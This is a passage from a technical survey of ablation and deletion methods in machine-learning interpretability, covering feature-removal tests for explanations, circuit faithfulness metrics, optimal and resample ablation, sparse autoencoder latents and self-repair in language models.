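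The difference between the ResNet and the transformer also appeared in their explanations. LIME turns regions of an image on and off and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the top-scoring regions agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. In a deletion test, the ResNet's own explanation did no better than one made for a different network or one made at random. The transformer's own explanation clearly did better than these alternatives. The test also distinguished good explanations from bad ones on a ResNet that they trained with half the patches missing, though this was a different network from the original ResNet.

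These experiments are good evidence that black squares spoil deletion tests on ordinary ResNets. They are weaker evidence that dropping tokens is neutral, because the main comparison changes both the network and the method of deletion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work which found that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks like ResNet when large regions of an image are covered. Dropping tokens also uses no fill colour, so the transformer's explanations can't vary with it, and their consistency doesn't show that they are correct.

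Inside an attention head, even dropping a token amounts to replacing it. A head takes a weighted average of the values it reads from the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and the values are 8, 2 and 6, so the head returns 6. Without the first token, the other two get weights of 0.5 each and the head returns 4. It would also have returned 4 if the first token had stayed and its value had been 4, the average of the other two. Dropping a token therefore has the same effect on the head as replacing the token's value with a weighted average of the remaining values, which may well be a gentler replacement than a black square.

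### Training a model to expect missing text

Words seem easier to remove than pixels, since a sentence can be shorter. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to remove words. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy.

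The two best methods were blocking attention to the missing tokens and replacing them with the mask token used in the models' early training. Replacing a token's internal numbers with zeros did up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. Cutting the words out and closing the gap did up to 4.72 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues tested the most natural-looking replacement by having a language model propose plausible words for the gaps and averaging the predictions over its proposals. Accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method. They treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the model being explained, but it can also fall because a plausible new word is evidence for a different answer, as "practice" was in Lu's film review. A realistic replacement makes the input less strange but may increase what Li and Janson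 call spoofing.

Hase and colleagues also object to how the problem is usually stated. When a given model's confidence drops after a deletion, the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced some features and this model responded. Had the model seen such inputs in training, they write, "we would be talking about a different model". Their own complaint is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and an explanation based on deletion may partly reflect other things. For example, a model that judges the sentiment of single words may never have seen the mask token in that task. Every deletion compares a word's score with the mask token's score. Since no training example for the task taught the model how to score the mask token, that score depends largely on the model's starting weights and other chance factors in training.

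Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. Each training example appears twice with the same correct answer, once complete and once with between 50% and 95% of its tokens missing. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

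For each text, Hase and colleagues tried up to about 1,000 random selections of words and kept the one that left the model most confident in its original answer. On the sentence-pair task, ordinary models were on average 1.54 points more confident with only the selected words than with the full text, while models trained with gaps were 15.38 points less confident. Unfamiliar fragments seem to produce extreme outputs from ordinary models, so a high score may mean only that the search found a fragment with that effect.

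Unlike ROAR, this design explains and tests the same model, but it can't help somebody who already has a model that never saw gaps in training. It also changes how the model handles gaps. Since the correct answer stays the same when the decisive words are missing, the model learns to guess the likely answer from the words that remain. That brings its outputs closer to those that conditional Shapley values use, so it is similarly unclear whether they reflect what the model uses or what the data would let it infer.

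### Correcting the output instead

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) look for a repair that needs less computation. Their example is a network that detects a tumour in a brain scan, but classifies the scan as healthy when black squares cover irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic tissue, but they warn that such methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts. The result would then depend on two models, and an error by the generative model would look like a property of the classifier.

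They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after deletion:

bias = D_KL(class frequencies on altered inputs ‖ class frequencies on original inputs),

where D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions and equals 0 when they match. Their method, MCal, leaves the network alone and adds a simple correction to its outputs, Wz + b, where z is the list of scores for the classes. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the original prediction on the complete one. With two classes, that means six adjustable numbers.

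On eight medical data sets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did. Using a model's built-in support for missing values didn't always help. When Sridhar and colleagues did so with XGBoost, a tree-based method, it became more biased on two of the tabular data sets.

The results show that much of the shift towards "healthy" is easy to undo, but not that the corrected answers are the right ones for an explanation. If the black squares cover the tumour, "healthy" is a sensible answer, yet the correction is still meant to produce "tumour". The measure also uses only overall frequencies, so a model that predicted "tumour" as often as before, but without using the scans, would have a bias of zero.

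### Deletion scores and the people who read explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether Shapley explanations with better deletion scores are more helpful, and found that participants' confidence rose but their decisions didn't improve. Five of the participants were professional analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud, and each data set had two models. Participants saw explanations from different value functions, and sometimes no explanation, without knowing which value function was used. Each explanation had a chart of the four features with the most credit, along with a few automatically written reasons. After each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

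The researchers also ran deletion and insertion tests, which measured how the model's uncertainty changed as they removed or restored features. Five of the eight value functions show the pattern. A figure above 1 in the last column means the odds of a "clear" rating are better than average.

| Source of the absent values | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds of "clear" |
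|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Average of each feature | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 |
| Cases that share the present features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| Cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Participants found the version that scored best on the deletion test the most confusing, and the version that scored best on the insertion test the second most confusing. The version they found clearest had one of the lowest insertion scores. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence after controlling for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. Many researchers assume that explanations are easier to read when they concentrate the credit on a few features, but these explanations were associated with lower confidence.

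The deletion scores varied a lot between data sets and models, so the gaps in that column are uncertain. The mismatch also doesn't prove the deletion test wrong, because how clear an explanation is doesn't determine how accurately it describes the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend reserving deletion scores for debugging, and testing explanations on people before relying on them in practice. They studied only tabular data in controlled sessions, so analysts who use such explanations every day might learn to read them differently.

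## Experiments that replace internal activations

Replacing activations inside a network creates the same ambiguity as painting over pixels. If the output changes, the network may have lost information it needed, or the replacement may have disrupted its computation. The second possibility is harder to spot inside the network. A photograph with black squares looks odd, but a list of several hundred numbers looks much the same whether or not the network could ever have produced it.

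### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers run many of these experiments to find or test a circuit, a small part of a network that they believe carries out a particular task. To test a proposed circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remainder behaves like the whole network. They call this closeness the circuit's faithfulness.

Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the best-known example, a circuit that lets GPT-2 small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the right name normally beats the wrong one by some margin. Faithfulness in this case is the share of the margin that survives:

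faithfulness = 100% × (margin with only the circuit intact) / (margin in the whole model)

Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of components outside their circuit with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's margin.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different scores, some above 100% and some below zero. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores also fell when the ablation covered every word position instead of sparing those specified in the circuit. Averaging over a larger reference set of sentences gave higher scores.

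One of the largest differences came from ablating connections instead of components. Replacing a connection changes the input to only one later component, whereas replacing a component's output changes the input to all of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections, at the word positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit then favored the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it was missing something that normally weakens this preference. Because this version of the test fits the original hypothesis best, the result is a problem for that hypothesis.

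The faithfulness score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the whole model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives a faithfulness of 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 538%, because the second sentence scores 1,000%. Miller and colleagues found real sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual sentences.

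In a comparison of seven earlier studies of circuits, no two had used the same procedure. The difference between a score of 87% in one paper and 95% in another may therefore come more from the procedures than from the circuits.

### A network whose circuit is known

Researchers can't look up the correct circuit in a trained network to check which procedure finds it. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers that a program called Tracr builds directly from written instructions. One of them takes a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x".

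One connection in this network supplies a later attention head with information about position, and the head uses nothing else from it. The positional information at a given position is the same in every string, so resample ablation, which substitutes an activation from another string, changes nothing. Zero ablation removes the information, and the network fails. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

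An earlier study by Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, which it treated as the correct answer. All three seemed to miss part of that circuit, but they used resampling or an approximation to it, not zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work with connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit instead, each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

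The same ambiguity affects the sentences about Mary and John. Every sentence in the test calls for a name, so any component that signals "a name comes next" does the same thing each time. Replacing its activation with an average or a resampled value preserves that signal, while replacing it with zero removes it. Miller and colleagues argue that the task can't be separated from the ablation method. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the choice of a name over other kinds of word, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

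### The smallest possible loss

Li and Janson accept that ablation methods disagree, but they think one of them has a special claim to measure a component's importance. They equate importance with the smallest loss possible under total ablation, where the replacement V is statistically independent of the input X. The loss gap is

gap(V) = E[L(f(X; a ← V), f(X))],

where L measures how far the ablated output is from the model's own normal output. A component that the model uses to make mistakes therefore still counts as important, because the comparison is with the model and not with the correct answers.

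Let g(v) be the average loss when the replacement is always the constant v. Because V is independent of X, the loss gap is an average of the values of g, so it can't be below the smallest of them:

gap(V) = E[g(V)] ≥ min g(v) = g(a*).

The proof doesn't extend to counterfactual ablation, whose replacement still depends on X.

Li and Janson measured the gaps for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the optimal gap as a share of each method's gap, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

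| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled activation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over renamed sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over the original sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation can be avoided without giving the model any information about the input. Li and Janson attribute this 89% to spoofing by the replacement value and the rest to the deletion of information. The rest may also include a little spoofing, since any replacement value may affect later layers as if it were information about the input.

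Resampling can increase the loss more than the optimal constant does even without producing strange activations. If the output is proportional to the activation and the loss is the squared difference, the mean is the optimal constant, and resampling gives exactly twice the loss because the inserted value varies as much as the original did. The optimal gap would then be 50% of the resampling gap even in a network that handles every replacement smoothly. The measured figure for GPT-2 small is much lower, at 17.7%, so something else also contributes there, but 50% is the fairer baseline.

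The gaps between methods are also large when many connections are ablated together. With circuits of 1,000 connections for the same task, optimal ablation of the connections outside the circuit gave 32% less loss than counterfactual ablation, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought.

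As further evidence, they compared circuits that researchers had worked out by hand with circuits that a computer search had tuned to each ablation method. They did this on the task with names and on one where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 70% to 85% less loss than the handmade ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% less loss on names and 42% less on years. If the handmade circuits contain the important components, side effects of ablation were inflating their loss under the other methods.

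### Whether the best performance measures importance

The argument for using the optimal constant is strong if a component's importance means the value of the information it provides about the current input. But researchers also use "important" in other senses.

On a set of sentences that all need a name next, the best constant can include the signal that a name comes next, so a component that supplies only this signal has an optimal gap of zero. On a wider range of text, the component's output would vary from sentence to sentence and its gap would be positive. Optimal ablation therefore measures importance within a chosen set of inputs. Mean ablation also depends on the set, but in optimal ablation the researcher also trains the constant to help the model on that set.

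A trained constant also adds something the original network never had. It contains no information about the particular sentence, but it can contain a good deal about the task. This may matter little when a researcher ablates a single head. But when a researcher ablates most of the network to test a circuit, hundreds of constants together support the remaining components, and a low loss shows that the circuit is sufficient with that support. Li and Janson limit the support by using one constant for each component, however many of its connections they ablate. Testing on new sentences would show whether the constants merely fit the training examples, but not whether the network could have performed the task without them.

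Li and Janson's experiment on stored facts needs similar care. An earlier method, causal tracing, gives a model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", scrambles the words for the subject with random noise, and then restores some of the original activations to see whether the model again answers "Paris". Li and Janson replaced the noise with a trained constant in the larger model GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, restoring any group of five attention layers at that word recovered at most 20.2%. For groups in the middle of the network, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

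They interpret the sharper contrast as locating the fact more precisely. However, they trained the constant to make the restored prediction as good as possible, so part of the peak's height comes from that training. The low values in the middle are more persuasive, because the same training should have raised them too.

### Causal scrubbing

The strongest case for resampling comes from causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a researcher starts with a hypothesis about what a component does. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for that component, and the researcher then swaps activations between them.

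If a head records only the tense of a sentence, its activation on one past-tense sentence should work just as well on another. To test this, the researcher replaces the head's activation on a past-tense sentence with its activation on a random other one and checks whether the model performs as before. A large drop in performance counts against the hypothesis. Ordinary resample ablation tests the most extreme hypothesis of this kind, that the component contributes nothing relevant, so the replacement activation can come from any input.

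Mean ablation can't test claims like these. In the toy network with output (a − 2)², the values 1 and 3 give the same output, but mean ablation changes that output and could wrongly suggest that the network distinguishes between them. Replacing an activation with an optimal constant can't test a more detailed hypothesis either, because it removes information about tense along with everything else.

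Causal scrubbing also suggests a different interpretation of spoofing. If a head's output indicates to later layers that the sentence is about Alice when it is about Mary, and the model then answers wrongly, Li and Janson count the extra harm as a distortion. But someone testing whether the model uses the name from this head would count the wrong answer as evidence that it does. Resampling is well suited to deciding whether two activations are equivalent, and the optimal constant to measuring how much worse the model performs without either.

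The full method treats each route from input to output separately, so a component can receive different replacements on different routes. Miller and colleagues describe the method as rigorous, but it is often impractical because, as they point out, the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### An average in the middle of a circle

The usual argument for resampling over averaging is that the component produces the resampled activation on some input, but may never produce the average. For example, suppose a component represents the time on a clock as a point on a circle of radius 1, with noon at (0, 1) and three o'clock at (1, 0). If all times are equally common, the average is the centre, (0, 0), which doesn't represent any time and which no input produces.

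Whether this matters depends on the later layers. If they simply pass the two numbers on to the output, the centre is the least damaging constant replacement, even though it is off-distribution. It gives an average squared error of 1, compared with 2 for any fixed time or for a time drawn at random.

We can add a later unit that outputs ten times the shortfall whenever the point is less than 0.5 from the centre. Natural inputs never activate this unit, because all natural points are at a distance of 1. Replacing the point with the centre makes the unit output 5, which adds 25 to the squared error and brings the total to 26. The error under resampling is still 2. The optimal constant moves to a distance of about 0.495 from the centre, where the error is about 1.25. This constant barely activates the unit, but it is still in a region that natural inputs never reach.

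An off-distribution activation is harmless if it differs from natural activations only in a direction that the later layers ignore, because the output stays the same however unusual the value is. It causes problems when it triggers a response that plays no part in normal operation. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites a finding by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues that replacing part of an activation can change a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the feature. A researcher who sees the change would naturally, but wrongly, attribute the effect to the part they replaced.

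The distance between an ablated activation and normal ones can serve as a warning, but the researcher still has to find out how the later layers respond to the ablated activation. The centre is equally far from the natural points in both versions of the clock, but only the second network has the extra unit.

Resampling can also put the activations at the centre of the circle. If a researcher treats the two coordinates as separate components and resamples only the second, a run at noon, (0, 1), with the second coordinate of three o'clock, (1, 0), becomes (0, 0). A run at three o'clock with the second coordinate of noon becomes (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Neither pair occurs naturally, although each number does. The same problem can arise when researchers resample many heads independently, just as replacing input features independently can give a man 190 cm tall a weight of 15 kg.

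### Damage from a push of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls*, published in November 2026, tries to separate the effect of losing a block's content from the effect of the disturbance that removing it causes. It studies MambaVision, an image-recognition network in which some blocks use attention and others use Mamba. Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average x̄, which is the same as adding x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If mean ablation adds (3, 0, −1), the control might add (−1, 3, 0), which has the same length but is unrelated to what the block computed.

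The control adds noise to the block's output without removing it, so later layers still receive the block's information. If ablating the block does no more damage than adding noise, the damage is poor evidence that the information mattered.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, real ablation and the shuffled control had almost equal effects. Removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy on 50,000 photographs by 1.13 percentage points, and ten shuffled controls lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Across all 12 blocks, real ablation and the control differed by 0.016 points, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points in one direction to 0.016 in the other. The block that seemed most important receives the largest perturbation, at a point where the network is very sensitive to perturbation.

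The control can detect content when a network has more of it. The study scores each network on a scale where 0 means the shuffled versions reproduce the damage of every block and 1 means the differences between real and shuffled ablation are as large as the damage. The small MambaVision scores 0.20, while DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, scores 0.91. But Swin-T, another attention network, scores 0.24, so low scores aren't unique to MambaVision. Ablating its blocks individually also does little damage, which leaves little for any control to account for.

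Shuffling can itself create unusual activations by moving a large value into a position that normally holds small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, performance fell by 10.1 points with shuffling but only 1.4 with the real ablation. The researchers therefore ran a second control that flips the signs of randomly chosen values without changing their size. In MambaVision, this control gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

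Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none, even though every inserted output was a real one from another photograph. The distance between two random activations is typically about √2 times the distance between one activation and the average, so resampling changes a block's output more. The same effect doubles the squared loss in the linear case.

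The averages need to come from inputs that match the ones being tested. When the researchers enlarged the photographs from 224 to 384 pixels across and recalculated the averages, real ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the control. With the old averages from the smaller photographs, the difference disappeared, because the mismatched averages had disturbed both runs in a similar way and hidden the effect of content.

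The choice of measure can even reverse the sign of an effect. Removing the last attention block made the network less accurate but raised the average probability it gave to the correct class. The study suggests ranking the classes by score and recording the correct class's rank, since a change that only makes the network more confident does not alter the order.

### The same conclusion with different sizes

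A study's conclusion can stay the same despite large disagreements about the size of an effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, tests whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, it finds the 0.1% of neurons that matter most, ablates them while the model performs another task, and compares the harm to tasks in the same domain with the harm to tasks in others.

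The main experiments use counterfactual ablation. For example, on a sentence that begins "The keys on the table", they replace the chosen neurons' values with those from "The key on the table", which needs a singular verb. The researchers repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, once with the mean as the replacement value and once with zero. The table lists the model's accuracy loss in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

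| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual: same / other | Mean: same / other | Zero: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Ablating a domain's neurons hurt tasks in that domain more than other tasks, for every domain and every ablation method. This is good evidence for the study's main claim, but the size of the effect varied much more with the method. Counterfactual ablation of the physical-reasoning neurons did about eight times as much damage as mean ablation. The results also don't reliably show which domain relies most on its own neurons, because it was formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation but language under zero ablation.

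Counterfactual ablation did the most damage in every domain, as the study expected. This may be partly because the researchers chose the neurons using a quick estimate of the effect of counterfactual replacement. Choosing them based on zero ablation might have produced a different set of neurons and a smaller gap between the methods. Zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in formal and social reasoning, so the results for GPT-2 small's heads and blocks don't generalize to these neurons.

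Li and Subramani report a similar check on circuits in five models with two to four billion weights. They ablated the circuit for each of six tasks, replacing its activations first with zero and then with their mean, and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks. The losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how the circuits were found. Their conclusions held under both methods. Removing a task's neurons lowered accuracy on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. For one way of finding circuits, the difference was 29.4 points with zero and 36.1 with the mean.

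How a circuit was found made more difference than how it was ablated. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits. Both estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on an altered input, but they trace that effect through the later layers differently. The two methods agreed on some questions. Li and Subramani counted a component as part of a task's circuit if it appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. These shared components made up 88.6% of a typical example's circuit with one method and 78.4% with the other. For neurons, the figures were only 3.9% and 4.5%.

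But the two methods mostly picked different components. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical circuits), their circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56. A researcher who used a single such circuit to find which heads add two numbers would therefore learn more about the search method than about addition.

These results don't contradict those of Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to the procedure. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left the rest of the network running. A faithfulness test usually keeps the circuit and replaces activations in the rest of the network, which is most of it, so the side effects of the replacement values have more chances to add up. Li and Subramani also looked for the same pattern across many tasks and models, and such a pattern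 can hold even if each number changes.

### Latents that are usually off

Zero is an arbitrary value for a head or a block. It may be a natural one for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction has a latent, a number that says how strongly the direction is present, and on any given word most latents are zero. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full activation is

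h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e,

where the zs are the latents, the ds are their directions and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write both common ablations as changes to this sum. Zero ablation of latent j subtracts zⱼdⱼ, and mean ablation adds (r − zⱼ)dⱼ, where r is the latent's average. Neither changes e. If the latent is already zero, zero ablation does nothing, but mean ablation switches it on slightly.

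If a latent is 50 on one word in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.5. On the rare word, zero ablation and mean ablation have almost the same effect, lowering the latent by 50 and 49.5. On the other 99 words, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds a little of an unrelated concept. The mean may also be a value the latent can never take, like the empty centre of the circle. The autoencoders in Li and Subramani's experiments set a latent to zero whenever it would fall below a threshold, so a latent with a threshold above 0.5 could never equal 0.5. For such a latent, zero is both the most common value and a sensible default.

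Setting a latent to a natural value can still produce an unnatural activation. If latents for "Paris" and "capital of France" normally appear together, switching off only the first leaves a combination that the later layers may never have received. Any information about Paris in the leftover e also stays in the ablated run. In Li and Subramani's tests on the model Gemma-2-2B, e contained between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer.

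Guo and colleagues give an example in which a latent's apparent relevance is misleading. The model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked latents by how closely their activity tracked the model's answers. Setting the top latent to zero hardly changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

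Their wider tests covered four models. They compared two ways to predict the effect of ablating a single latent. One used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change along the latent's direction. The other extrapolated from the correlation between the latent and the output on ordinary text. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the correlation did so in only 17% to 35%. The correlation scored low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last word, so it often predicted no change when the latent was active earlier in the sentence.

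Li and Subramani built whole circuits from latents in Gemma-2-2B and tested them with zero ablation. The circuits were about as specific to their tasks as circuits made of neurons, but had an average of 226 latents instead of 2,242 neurons. On the task with two names, 256 latents each appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. Setting all 256 to zero left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the highest-scoring tenth of the latents for each sentence instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the fixed wording of the sentences, while the latents that pick out the name differ from one sentence to the next.

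## Experiments on backup components and self-repair

Removing a component may do little harm because later parts of the network compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the component is unimportant.

### Three heads and eight backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* while working out GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred twice, and others steer attention away from it. Three "name-mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers simulated each name-mover head attending to a name, that name was among the head's top five output words more than 95%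 of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Removing all three name movers reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by only 5%, when it should have ruined the model's performance. The researchers repeated their search in the damaged network and found other heads that now pushed the output towards the right name. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

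A circuit that omits such backups can still match the whole model in a faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks that the two still behave alike. If a model has two paths, each sufficient for the task, a circuit with only one of them is faithful, but when that path is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model still works. The published circuit did well when the researchers removed random heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 87% of the model's normal margin.

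They guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The model was a 7-billion-weight member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its value on other prompts and let all the later layers respond.

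For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off.

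Late MLP blocks also contributed to the result, because they normally lower the score of the leading answer and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer is missing. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

An ablation can give the same result whether a later component backs up the removed one or normally cancels part of its output. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output. In one network, a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds, so the normal output is 0.3. In another, a later component supplies 70% of whatever is missing, so the normal output is 1. Removing the first component lowers the output by 0.3 in both networks. Only the second network has a backup. In the first, the later component has less to subtract, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In the model they studied, most of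 the response to ablating early layers came from attention, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from erasure.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the component that normally produces it or with those that would have compensated for its loss, and suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causation may help. Their two measures fit that theory, although they don't say so. They measure the total effect by changing one component and holding nothing else fixed, and the direct effect by changing it while holding every other component at its actual value, which is the largest possible contingency in Halpern's theory.

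Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Some of it came from small sets of late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. Some came from normalisation, in which the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5 and becomes (0.8, 0.6) after rescaling. If an ablated head supplied the whole of the 3, the stream becomes (4, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). The first number rises from 0.8 to 1, although the components that produced it have not changed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports another pattern, in which layers reduce the effect of the layers just before them.

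### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to old problems for counterfactual theories of causation. Researchers usually ablate components one at a time and keep those that change the output. Mueller argues that this systematically misses redundant causes. Backup heads are a case of preemption, like the two rocks, whereas in overdetermination both causes are fully active at once.

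Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that predicts the name of a country. Either alone raises the third neuron's activation to 0.9, and together they raise it to 0.95. Ablating either one lowers the activation by only 0.05, so a researcher who ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both.

Mueller expects that, in a case of preemption, ablating one component at a time will find the main component and miss only the backup. This seems too optimistic, because removing all three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's margin by only 5%. Ablation can therefore miss the main components as well as the backups when the backups are effective.

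The other problem Mueller raises is that dependence isn't always transitive, as in the case of the boulder and the hiker. Mueller thinks it usually isn't transitive in neural networks, because many neurons influence each later neuron and information can take many routes around any single neuron. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information has to pass through, such as the entire residual stream.

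A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output may therefore leave out the steps that build up an intermediate concept. An earlier study of the small language model Pythia 70M had found a latent that helps continue sequences like "1, 2, 3", but the study's circuit didn't show what activated the latent. Mueller repeated the analysis with the latent's own activation as the target and found a chain of earlier latents. The first detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and the last detect increasing sequences. The search also turned up latents that respond to numbers in citations. Including every local influence would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

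Mueller argues that missing a few components to keep the search manageable could bias the whole picture, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Another objection is that effects in networks come in degrees, so even a redundant cause should have some measurable effect. Mueller answers that component A's effect on the output may be small even if A strongly affects component B and B strongly affects the output. Researchers also usually apply a cut-off, which reduces the degrees to a list of causes and non-causes.

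The objection about degrees still has some merit, because Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push an output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, and ablating each one shows how much it contributes.

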